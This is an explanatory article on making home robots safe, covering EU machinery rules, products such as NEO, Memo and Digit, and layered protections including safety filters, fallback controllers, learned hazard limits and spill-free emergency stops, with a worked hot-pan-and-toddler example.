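Some of the regulation's requirements would be difficult for a general-purpose robot to meet. A self-evolving control system must not make a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A manufacturer could define the task as "household chores" and the space as "the home", but these definitions would hardly restrict the robot. The manufacturer must also make it possible to correct the machine at all times, and the machine must keep data on safety-related decisions for one year, which could help investigators find out why a robot failed to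 stop.

The regulation also requires a log of safety software versions that goes back five years. Its rules for "substantial modifications" cover only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A scheduled update to a robot's detector would therefore seem not to count, even if it made the detector worse. The manufacturer would still have to meet the general safety requirements.

The EU's AI Act would have added requirements for high-risk AI in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, removes most of those direct obligations to avoid two overlapping sets of rules. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

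Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls the removal of machinery from the AI Act's main list very concerning, because AI increasingly performs functions that protect workers' lives. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says the aim is to reorganise the obligations without abolishing them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The new deadline is the date the AI Act's own rules for such products would have taken effect, so the change need not delay protection. Manufacturers must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements from January 2027 in any case.

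The Machinery Regulation may not apply to home robots. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that are covered by EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment, and a home robot with Wi-Fi contains radio equipment. If authorities class a general-purpose robot with Wi-Fi as a household appliance, the regulation's compulsory outside assessment of learned safety functions will not apply to it.

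## What do the robots now entering homes rely on?

Very few families own a general-purpose robot. The best-documented group is 20 households that began testing Memo, a wheeled robot from the American company Sunday, in autumn 2026. *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Sunday picked the families from a waiting list and that Memo needed no extra training for their homes. Over several weeks, Memo did 121 folding jobs, about six per household, and handled 1,860 garments. It worked without remote control 99.8 per cent of the time. Sunday had planned a test with 50 households, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025).

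The best-known walking robot for the home is NEO, from the Californian company 1X. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) announced it in *NEO Home Robot* at $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first deliveries in 2026. Customers reserved 10,000 robots in five days. But in April, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) said the first robots off the production line were going mainly to the company's own staff to test at home. Some customers would get their robots in 2026 and others later. In early November, Koetsier (2026) still called NEO "upcoming" in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*.

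Figure, another Californian company, has tested its humanoids in 30 homes that were new to them. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that they completed 56 per cent of the trials, which were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. A model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour completed 9 per cent. These were company tests, not sales to families.

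Other makers are taking orders. Morgan (2026), in *Forget the LG CLOiD*, reported in July that Weave Robotics had opened pre-orders for Isaac 1, an $8,000 robot that folds laundry. Tuesday Labs is taking deposits for Voxel, a two-legged robot meant to fetch things and water plants. Its target for deliveries is 2028 or later, and Voxel still needs a major hardware redesign, according to the robotics news digest *Media Monitor* (2026).

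Chinese companies make far more humanoids, but mostly for places other than homes. Counterpoint Research counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The Chinese company AgiBot had the largest share, and most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 and that only a few thousand do real work. Buyers wanted most of the others for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026).

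### Wheels, legs and soft covers

Memo and NEO show two different ways of limiting the body.

| | Memo | NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Wheels | Two legs |
| If the power fails | Stays upright | May fall |
| Covering | Soft silicone | Flexible lattice under a knitted suit |
| Chores | Folding laundry in the autumn trial | Fetching, tidying and other chores, but nothing hot, heavy or sharp for now |
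| Remote operators | 0.2% of working time in the autumn trial | Scheduled sessions for chores it doesn't know |
| Stage in late 2026 | 20 test households | Tests in employees' homes, with customer deliveries promised |

Sunday chose wheels for balance and lower weight, which means that Memo can't carry the laundry upstairs.

NEO can in principle go wherever a person can walk, so 1X has to make its body less dangerous in other ways. The robot is about 1.68 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, less than half as much as Unitree's 1.8-metre H2. Its motors move the joints by pulling on tendons. 1X's product page, *NEO Home Robot*, describes joints that are easy to push back by hand and covers that keep fingers out of them. NEO could still crush someone's fingers by trapping their hand against a drawer.

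1X also lists a Head Injury Criterion score below 250 for NEO. The American crash-test standard for cars, FMVSS 208, allows 700 for an average adult dummy and 390 for a dummy of a one-year-old, so a blow that scored 250 would be unlikely to cause a severe head injury. But the criterion was designed for severe injuries, and a robot can break a finger or cut a lip without affecting the score. 1X's specification also doesn't state what kind of impact the score describes, and a swinging hand would give a very different result from a whole robot toppling onto someone.

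The listed top speeds are high for a robot that shares a kitchen with people. NEO's hands can move at 8 metres per second. If the moving hand and forearm had an effective mass of only 2 kilograms and padding as soft as a human chest, the limit for a blow to the face under the ISO contact formula would be about 0.4 metres per second, a twentieth of the top speed. NEO's listed walking speed of 1.4 metres per second is more than three times the limit for a 30-kilogram mass hitting someone's chest.

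NEO doesn't normally move at its top speed. Fortune (2026) describes it as slow and soft. But as with a factory arm, slow movement counts as protection only if a safety function enforces it, either by detecting people or by capping the speed at all times.

1X relies partly on improving the agent too. Its factory announcement describes an onboard computer that runs AI models for "safety-critical functions" as well as for perception and reasoning. Because the models run inside the robot, a poor internet connection doesn't delay their response. Neither the announcement nor the specification gives a figure for how often they miss a person.

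### Chores the robot may not do

Fortune (2025) reported that NEO was not to handle anything hot, heavy or sharp for the time being, so it could not make a cup of tea. This restriction rules out many of the task hazards that a soft body can't prevent, such as spilling boiling water on a toddler.

The rule is simple to apply to a request such as "make me some tea" but harder to apply during a permitted chore. A reporter from *The Wall Street Journal* had NEO load a dishwasher, and dirty dishes usually include knives. A mug on the table may hold cold coffee or hot tea, and a cracked glass becomes sharp when it breaks. NEO has to recognise these hazards to obey the rule, so the ban still depends partly on its perception.

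The ban on hot, heavy and sharp things doesn't cover other dangers, such as bleach, pills, small toys near a baby or a blanket that the robot leaves on a heater.

Other companies have made a similar choice less explicitly. Memo folds clothes, Figure's home tests used towels and bedding, and Weave advertises laundry. These chores are a sensible place to start because dropping a jumper rarely hurts anyone, but success with them is weak evidence that a robot can cook safely. Even if nobody was hurt in any of Memo's 121 jobs, that would only rule out an injury rate above about one in 40 folding jobs (with 95 per cent confidence), and the risk from hot pans would still be unknown.

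No-go zones like those for robot vacuums could keep a robot such as NEO out of a bathroom or nursery. They might protect privacy more than physical safety, especially when a stranger is looking through the robot's cameras.

### An operator in a headset

When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule a session with what 1X calls an Expert. This employee puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and guides its body. The sessions also help NEO learn, so it should need fewer of them over time.

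A human operator is much better than an interlock at recognising task hazards. An operator who sees ammonia beside the bleach can leave both bottles alone without needing a rule about them. The operator can also notice that a child looks upset or that an older person is about to stand up. Blurring faces to protect the family's privacy might hide some of these signs.

But remote operation doesn't make NEO skilful. In the *Wall Street Journal* test, in which Fortune reports that a person controlled the robot for every task, NEO fetched water from the fridge but struggled to fold a sweater. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* attributes some of the awkwardness to the equipment, because a headset and two handheld controllers don't let the operator feel whether a surface is soft or fragile. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, describes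 NEO's newer hands, which have touch sensors and force control. These could limit the grip on a glass even when the operator can't feel it.

The connection to the operator adds a delay. If the picture and the operator's command together take 0.2 seconds to travel, the robot's hand, moving at 1 metre per second, goes 20 centimetres in that time, and further while the operator reacts. A child can put a hand in the way faster than this, so the robot needs its own way to stop. If the connection drops, the robot also has to keep its balance and deal with whatever it is holding.

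Owners can also pilot NEO through an app and a headset, "from anywhere in the world," according to 1X's advertising. An owner steering it from an office can't see what is behind it and may have no training, whereas a trained factory worker stands beside a slowed-down robot and holds an enabling switch. A thief or stalker who got into the owner's account could have the same access.

The number of operators depends on how much help the robots need. If 10,000 robots each needed an hour of help a day, 1X would need about 1,250 people working eight-hour shifts. If each robot worked four hours a day and needed help for only 0.2 per cent of that time, as Memo did, ten people would be enough, provided the requests were spread evenly through the day.

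But an operator who is present for 0.2 per cent of the time can't watch for danger during the rest. Memo's human interventions lasted less than three minutes on average, so there was at least one for every 25 hours of folding. Between interventions, the household depended on the robot to operate safely. As robots become more independent, remote operators will protect people less unless the robots can recognise danger and call for help early enough.

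### Why Digit kneels

Agility Robotics' Digit is a two-legged robot that moves containers in warehouses and factories. Agility at first kept Digit in fenced work areas, where the fence protected people whatever the robot did. The newer version detects people and lowers itself when one approaches.

Digit kneels because it could fall on someone if it stopped on its feet and then lost power. Kneeling lowers its center of gravity and gives it more support on the floor, so it can then cut power to its motors with much less risk of hurting someone.

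The walking robot has to detect people early because it needs time to kneel. Suppose detection takes half a second and kneeling takes two seconds (both times are invented). A person walking at 1.6 metres per second would cover 4 metres in that time, and the robot's reach and errors in the measured distance would add to the space needed. A walking robot may therefore need more space than an arm that can brake in a fraction of a second.

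中财网's *Figure零样本家务实测成功 人形机器人量产拐点将至* (2026) describes the fifth generation of Digit as having three layers that combine AI detection with independent safety hardware. A mistake in the learned model need not disable that hardware, but having the hardware doesn't prove that the whole sequence is reliable. For example, certifying the emergency stop would not cover the detection of people, and certifying the detector would not show that Digit can always get down in time. A buyer needs to know which functions an outside body has tested, and at what performance level. The ISO standard for such robots is still a draft.

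Digit's record at work is also short. According to Nexithon Technologies, Agility earned $174,362 and sold no robots in the first half of 2026, and reported in its filing that it had three robots at its flagship customer. Three robots working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would collect 6,000 hours annually, or 0.2% of the 3 million failure-free hours needed to show that a safety function meets even the upper limit of level d. A company related to Agility has ordered 1,000 robots, due to ship in 2027, which could produce evidence much faster.

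Kneeling would be harder to use in a home than in a warehouse, where operators can keep the floor flat and clear and tell workers how to approach the robot. In a hallway, a kneeling robot could block the only way out, and on stairs it might have nowhere to kneel. A baby or a cat could be under it when it starts to go down. The movement might also spill a bowl of soup the robot is carrying, though goods in a closed container would probably be fine.

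People also come close far more often at home. If Digit knelt each time someone passed within a few metres, it would kneel and get up again repeatedly during dinner. An owner could shorten the detection distance, but then the robot might still be standing when someone reached it.

### A kicked child and a lawsuit

In June 2026, a Unitree robot kicked a child at a public show. Whatever should have kept the audience at a safe distance was missing or had failed. A barrier beyond the robot's reach would have prevented the kick regardless of what the software did.

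Whether another measure failed too depends on how the robot was controlled. If it was running a fixed routine, it would have kicked whether or not anyone was there, and it needed a sensor that could interrupt the routine. If someone was steering it, that person either didn't see the child or couldn't stop the leg in time. If learned software chose the movement, the software either failed to detect the child or chose an unsafe movement. A lighter leg or softer foot might have made the kick less harmful in any of these cases.

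The accident is relevant to homes because shows also bring humanoids close to children who have had no safety training. Shipments of thousands of robots to theme parks and shops will give makers experience with the public, but a show can use a rope and an attendant, which a family making dinner doesn't have.

Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California in November 2025. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned executives that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. According to his complaint, a malfunctioning robot had already cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

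These are one side's claims in an employment dispute, so they don't establish that Figure's robots are unsafe. If the account of the refrigerator is right, the robot's force was not limited at the time to a level suitable for contact with people, and better perception would not have helped much during a malfunction. Figure announced a new model for the home, Figure 03, in October 2025, a month before the lawsuit. It has a soft fabric cover and foam over places that could pinch someone, which soften a blow but don't limit the strength of the motors.

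There is no well-documented case yet of a general-purpose robot injuring someone in a customer's home, but so few robots are in customers' homes that this is weak evidence of safety. A small injury might also never become public, particularly while the testers work for the manufacturer. Fortune reported that NEO sometimes falls over. Its soft covering may have worked as intended in those falls, but its balance failed, and whether such a fall hurts anyone depends on where they are standing.

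### Brooks's three metres

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, advises people to stay at least three metres away from full-size walking robots. *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (Brooks, 2025) bases this advice on the energy such robots need to stay upright. When a robot starts to lose its balance, its motors have to move its heavy legs quickly, and a leg or the whole falling robot may hit someone nearby.

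Falls are much more dangerous with larger robots. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it about eight times as heavy. Its weight falls from twice the height, so toppling releases about 16 times as much energy. Brooks therefore doesn't think people can judge the safety of large walking robots from their experience with small ones, which are often fairly harmless when they fall.

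Three metres is a reasonable distance to keep from a robot the size of Unitree's H2. If it fell flat with an arm stretched out, it could reach roughly 2.4 metres from its feet, and it might stumble a step before falling. But a circle of that three-metre radius covers 28 square metres, more than many living rooms, so following the advice at home would usually mean leaving the room. The robot could still tidy up while everyone was out, but it could not help someone out of a chair.

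Brooks has an interest in one side of this debate, since he also co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses. But his argument doesn't depend on that interest, and the builders of home robots have responded to the same problem in their designs. Sunday avoids it by using wheels, so its robot can't climb stairs. Agility lowers its robot before a person arrives, which works only if the robot detects the person in time.

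1X relies on low weight and soft padding to make its walking robot, NEO, safe to live with. Jang and colleagues call NEO the safest humanoid on earth. Its low weight helps, because a 30-kilogram robot releases less than half as much energy in a fall as a 70-kilogram one of the same height. But if even a small part of that energy reached a person, it would exceed the contact limit for an adult's chest many times over. The padding would absorb some of the energy, and 1X could show how much by cutting NEO's power while it stood next to a child-sized dummy and publishing the forces.

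## Can the approaches be combined in one robot?

Home robots already combine several kinds of protection. 1X's NEO, for example, has a light, padded body, a list of banned chores and onboard AI models for safety. Researchers have proposed layering such protections, so that a mistake in one layer harms someone only if the other layers fail too.

Suppose the robot has to carry a pan of boiling water three metres from the hob to the sink, and a toddler walks into the kitchen. A layered robot would work like this:

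1. A learned model proposes the next movement, such as heading for the sink at 0.8 metres per second (m/s).
2. A safety filter, which is a separate program, compares the proposal with stated limits many times a second. It passes movements that respect the limits and changes or blocks the rest.
3. A trusted fallback controller takes over if the filter can't find a safe version of the movement. This small program does one thing, such as slowing gently, keeping the pan level and putting it down at the back of the counter. Engineers can test it thoroughly because it does so little.
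4. Hardware limits, such as weak motors, padding and a locking lid on the pan, apply whatever the software does.

| Layer | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | The water is boiling and the child may grab the handle | A child that it mistakes for a pile of laundry |
| Safety filter | A movement that would bring the pan too close to the child | A child that no sensor has detected, or a hazard that nobody has turned into a limit |
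| Fallback controller | A route that has become unsafe halfway | A child who arrives before the robot can put the pan down |
| Hardware limits | A hard blow from the arm and, with a lid, most of a spill | Steam and hot metal |

### How a filter limits a movement

Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how much safety margin the robot has left. The margin, h, is positive when the robot is within its limit, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. At every moment, the filter requires:

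dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and α sets how quickly the robot may reduce the margin. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may reduce it.

In one dimension, let d be the distance in metres between the pan and the child, and let the limit be 1 metre. The margin is then h = d − 1. If the child stands still and the robot approaches at speed v, the margin shrinks at speed v, so the rule becomes:

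v ≤ α(d − 1)

If the child also walks towards the robot at speed w, the margin shrinks faster, and the robot's speed has to stay below α(d − 1) − w. The table uses α = 0.5 per second.

| Distance to the child | Top speed if the child stands still | Top speed if the child approaches at 0.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.2 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | Must back away at 0.3 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | Must back away at 0.8 m/s |

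If the learned model proposes 0.8 m/s towards a child who is standing still, the filter allows that speed at 3 metres but cuts it to 0.5 m/s at 2 metres. In theory the pan approaches the one-metre boundary but never crosses it. A real robot can also move sideways, so the filter selects the permitted movement that differs least from the proposed one. The robot may then curve around the child instead of stopping.

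The choice of α also affects how much the water tilts, because a robot that follows the limit exactly brakes at α × v. At 1 m/s with α = 0.5, that is 0.5 metres per second squared, which tilts the water's surface by about 3 degrees. With α = 2, the robot could keep moving at 1 m/s until it was 1.5 metres from the child, but would then brake four times as hard. The surface would tilt by about 12 degrees, and the water at the edge of a 24-centimetre pan would rise by about 2.5 centimetres. Sloshing could take it higher.

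The rule protects the child only if the robot can follow it. If the child keeps coming and a counter is behind the robot, the robot can't back away and has no permitted movement left.

### Turning a scene into limits

A filter also has to be given the boundary it enforces. Data from a distance sensor doesn't show that the pan is hot, or that a hot pan should stay farther from a child than a cold one. A learned model can supply that information.

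Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built such a system for a Franka arm. Software makes a three-dimensional map of the scene from 50 to 200 camera images and labels the objects in it. A language model, GPT-4o, then answers simple questions, such as whether it is unsafe to hold a cup of water above a laptop. The system asks each question several times and takes the majority answer. If the answer is yes, the software extends the laptop's shape upwards into a column, and the filter keeps the robot's hand out of the column as if it were solid. Other answers make the arm approach an object more slowly or keep the cup upright.

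In the main test, a person steered the arm by remote control, with five runs for each combination of scene and object. For four of the eight combinations, the table shows the share of time that the arm was breaking at least one limit.

| Objects in the scene | Object in the hand | No filter | Filter for physical limits only | Filter with learned limits too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | Dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
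| Books | Cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | Cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel | Knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The arm could pass over the books and turn its hand freely when carrying the dry sponge, but when carrying the cup of water it had to avoid the space above the books, and its median turning speed was 75 per cent lower. In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

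The zeros show that the filter enforced the limits it was given, but not that those limits covered every danger. On a separate set of more than 50 limits, the language model found 99 per cent of the limits it should have, after Brunke and colleagues had refined the prompt. Only 60 per cent of the limits it proposed were correct. Unnecessary limits make a robot slower and clumsier, while a missing one could lead to a burn. Nothing in the scenes moved unless the robot moved it, so the experiments provide little evidence about safety around toddlers.

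*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called CORE on mobile robots. A vision-language model writes rules based on the camera image, such as "the area around the wet-floor sign is unsafe". Other software finds the sign in the image, uses depth measurements to mark the area on a floor map, and passes the boundary to a filter.

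CORE was tested in 30 trials on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot, in a laboratory with people, desks and hazard signs. The planned route was safe in half of the trials, and CORE was supposed to leave it alone. In the other half, the route led somewhere unsafe. CORE did the right thing in 26 trials, 13 of each kind. A filter that only avoided obstacles allowed all the safe routes but stopped none of the unsafe ones.

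In one of CORE's four failures, the model wrote a rule that was too strict and blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified something or put a boundary in the wrong place. None of the failures came from the enforcement step. Thirty trials are too few to rule out an enforcement failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, but the results suggest that CORE is more likely to fail when working out what the limits should be than when enforcing them.

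CORE's model took an average of 4.1 seconds to produce its rules. A toddler walking at 0.8 m/s covers about 3.3 metres in that time, enough to cross the kitchen. The robot would therefore need the rule "keep a hot pan at least a metre from any child" before it lifted the pan. A faster sensor could then track the child while the filter applied the rule. The filter in the cup-and-sponge experiments ran 45 times a second because the language model had already produced the rules.

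### Stopping with a pan in hand

A factory robot can usually respond to a surprise by stopping. A robot carrying boiling water could scald the child by stopping too hard.

In *Model-Predictive Spill-Free Emergency Stopping for Liquid-Manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) tested emergency stops with a fixed arm carrying an open container, 8 centimetres across and filled with water to a depth of 6 centimetres. When the arm was moving at about 0.5 m/s, a stop that ignored the water took 0.72 seconds and tilted the water's surface by 26.4 degrees. A controller that predicted the sloshing took 0.99 seconds and kept the tilt to 5 degrees. At another point in the movement, the two methods were about equally fast, so a gentle stop doesn't always take longer.

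The same 26.4-degree tilt in a 24-centimetre pan would raise the water by about 6 centimetres at the edge. But the gentler stop takes an extra 0.27 seconds, in which a child approaching at 0.8 m/s gets about 20 centimetres closer. The method also treats all directions as equally dangerous, although spilling towards the wall would be better than spilling towards the child.

Even after a perfect stop, the robot is still holding a pan of boiling water with a toddler coming towards it. Cutting the power could be worse, because the arm might sag and tip the pan unless brakes in its joints hold it still. A two-legged robot might fall over with the pan. It could kneel first, as Agility's Digit does, but that takes time and could spill the water.

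The fallback therefore has to end with the pan somewhere it can stay, such as the back of the counter, and the robot must still have time to get it there. The filter can test this before every step by simulating the step followed by the fallback. If the fallback would fail, the filter changes the step or starts the fallback immediately.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (Kim, Fradi and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with a vision-language model that predicts what is about to happen, such as a loose ceiling light falling or a stack of boxes collapsing. In simulations with a four-legged robot, 99.3 per cent of runs were safe, compared with 43.3 per cent for a similar filter that used only the objects' current positions. The method covers only objects on a supplied list. It also assumes that the robot's actions don't affect how those objects move, which is false when, for example, a toddler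 runs up to look at the robot.

If putting the pan down takes 3 seconds, a child walking at 0.8 m/s covers 2.4 metres in that time. To keep the pan at least a metre from the child, the robot has to start putting it down when the child is 3.4 metres away. Many kitchens have a doorway closer than that, so a robot using this test should not lift the pan until someone has closed the door or is holding the child. A gate would make the problem much easier to handle in software.

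### Separate modules or one trained system?

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety checks must be separate from the model that chooses the robot's actions. Good training usually improves the model's behavior, but if the model makes a mistake in an unfamiliar kitchen, nothing stops the robot from acting on it without a separate check. Engineers can also test and update that check without retraining the rest of the robot.

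One proposal uses two checks because dangers arise at different speeds. A "decision gate" reviews the plan and can reject it or ask the user a question. An "action gate" checks each motor command and can slow or redirect the arm.

The two gates have to work together, as their example of a hot pan and a child shows. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might cancel the plan halfway and leave the robot standing still with the pan in its hand. In their design, the warning instead enlarges the forbidden zone around the child, for example from 0.3 metres for an ordinary collision risk to 1 metre for a hot pan. The action gate can then steer the pan to a safer place, and the decision gate steps in only if there is no safe path.

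Kim, Chen and colleagues argue from reasoning and examples, not from an experiment comparing the two designs. They also acknowledge that the checks may not be fully independent. If a foundation model does the checking, it may have learned from much the same data as the model it checks, so both could mistake the child for laundry. A large model may also take too long to review a plan, and the action gate would then have to slow the robot until the review is done.

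One argument for training a single system end to end is that separate modules can be mismatched, as Sinha and colleagues warn. A planner might instruct the arm to carry a pan to the sink without passing on the information that the water in it is boiling. A filter that checks only distance might then brake when a child comes near, and spill the water. A single model could in principle use everything it observes at once, tilting the pan to counter the slosh while turning away from the child.

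Separate checks may also fail to cover everything the robot can do. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) argues that fixed rules and task-specific guardrails don't scale to models that can combine actions in new ways. Sinha and colleagues similarly argue that a generalist robot's guardrails may need to understand as much about the world as the robot does. Such a guardrail could be as hard to verify as the model it checks.

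*SafeDojo* (2026) builds safety into the model by training the robot with a world model that predicts harm, including delayed harm, and teaching it to keep that harm low. *VLSA* (2025) instead adds a separate layer of limits to an existing model. It argues that reinforcement learning usually treats safety as a penalty to trade against success, not as a hard limit. Training can make spills rarer, but it can't block a particular movement that is about to cause one.

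Filters also have drawbacks. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) note in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that finding a safe replacement for an action can be slow, and that the replacement may be a poor way to do the job. They instead divide the robot's software in two. A large model interprets images and instructions and sends a short list of numbers to a much smaller network, which has its own distance or position sensors and chooses the final movement. Verification software can work out in advance, with a small chance of error, in which situations the small network obeys its limits, so a filter has to check it only in the others. With that filter, the robots broke no safety limits in three simulated settings, and their performance fell only slightly.

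Another option is to vary how strict the filter is. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026), the filter gives a model more freedom when the model is confident. In early tests with small racing cars, this approach matched the lap times of the most permissive filter in familiar conditions and the safety of the strictest one in unfamiliar conditions. But a model can be confident and wrong, so the minimum distance between boiling water and a child should stay fixed.

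The two approaches can be combined. Training could teach the robot to wait until the child has left, so the filter would rarely have to intervene but would still be there when the robot fails to wait. Showing that a trained model needs no outside check would require reliability evidence that nobody has for a home robot.

### Wrong rules, old information and late reactions

The child can still get burned even if every layer works as designed. Tsai and colleagues describe three ways this can happen and call for "open-world safety", meaning protection that still holds in situations the developers didn't anticipate.

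**The filter enforces the wrong rule.** Suppose a tea towel hangs from the pan's handle and the filter measures only the distance from the child to the arm and pan. The child could pull the pan down by the towel while staying outside the filter's limit, either because the limit is the ordinary 0.3 metres or because the towel is long enough to reach from more than a metre away. The robot has to notice that the towel connects the child to the pan. If it can't see whether the towel is caught on the handle, Tsai and colleagues would have it look from another angle or ask someone before moving.

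**The filter uses old information.** The robot may see the child leave the kitchen and still treat the room as empty a minute later, when the child could have come back. This can happen with CORE's floor map, which counts how many measurements have marked each patch of floor as safe or unsafe and treats the patch as safe if at least half marked it safe. If ten images showed an empty patch and each image counted equally, it would take more than ten images of a danger there to change the result. That delay may be acceptable for a wet-floor sign, which stays in place, but not for a toddler who can walk into the patch at any moment.

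Changing tasks can cause the same problem. Suppose a parent interrupts the robot, which puts the pan on the counter and marks the job as cancelled. If the robot is later told to clear the counter, it might move the pan to the edge of a low table while the water is still hot. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping such a restriction until there is evidence that the danger has passed. A temperature reading would be enough evidence here, unlike a note saying "task cancelled".

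**The robot reacts too late.** If the child steps out from behind the kitchen island a metre away, the robot may recognise the danger immediately and still have no good option. Stopping hard would throw water forward, and stopping gently would bring the pan closer to the child. The robot should have slowed down before the blind corner or taken another route. Tsai and colleagues therefore want robots to keep at least one safe response available throughout a task. They also want to count a safely abandoned task as a success for safety, which here would include letting the pasta overcook to avoid scalding the child.

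Tsai and colleagues present thought experiments, not test results. They suggest testing late reactions with cool water and a padded moving obstacle, while varying the load, floor grip and available space. This would show how early a particular robot has to react, which testing its perception or its filter alone can't show.

### If the robot's software is compromised

If someone gains control of the robot's main software, its learned judgement no longer protects anyone. Limits set by the same software don't protect anyone either, because it could then report a hot pan as cold or an occupied kitchen as empty.

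The filter and the fallback controller still work only if they are separate from the main software. They need their own computer and sensors, every motor command has to pass through them, and the main software must not be able to change their settings. Tsai and colleagues assume that the robot's other software can't bypass the filter, and say that a compromised filter would need a separate security analysis. The small network designed by Corsi and colleagues comes close to this separation. Its verified limits hold whatever numbers the large model sends, as long as the network and its sensors are intact. But those limits cover things like distance and position, so they wouldn't stop the robot from tipping the pan.

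Sinha and colleagues suggest moving some security into the hardware, for example by authenticating sensor data and detecting tampering. These measures could stop false camera images from reaching the filter, but they wouldn't fix a bad limit.

Low weight, padding and weak motors still make a blow less harmful, but even a weak arm can spill a pan's contents if it can lift the pan. A locking lid helps only if the robot can't open it. A kitchen gate keeps the child away if the robot can't unlock it. Opening the gate should trigger a switch that starts the separate fallback controller without relying on the main software. If the robot is carrying the pan, the controller should put it down before turning off the motors.
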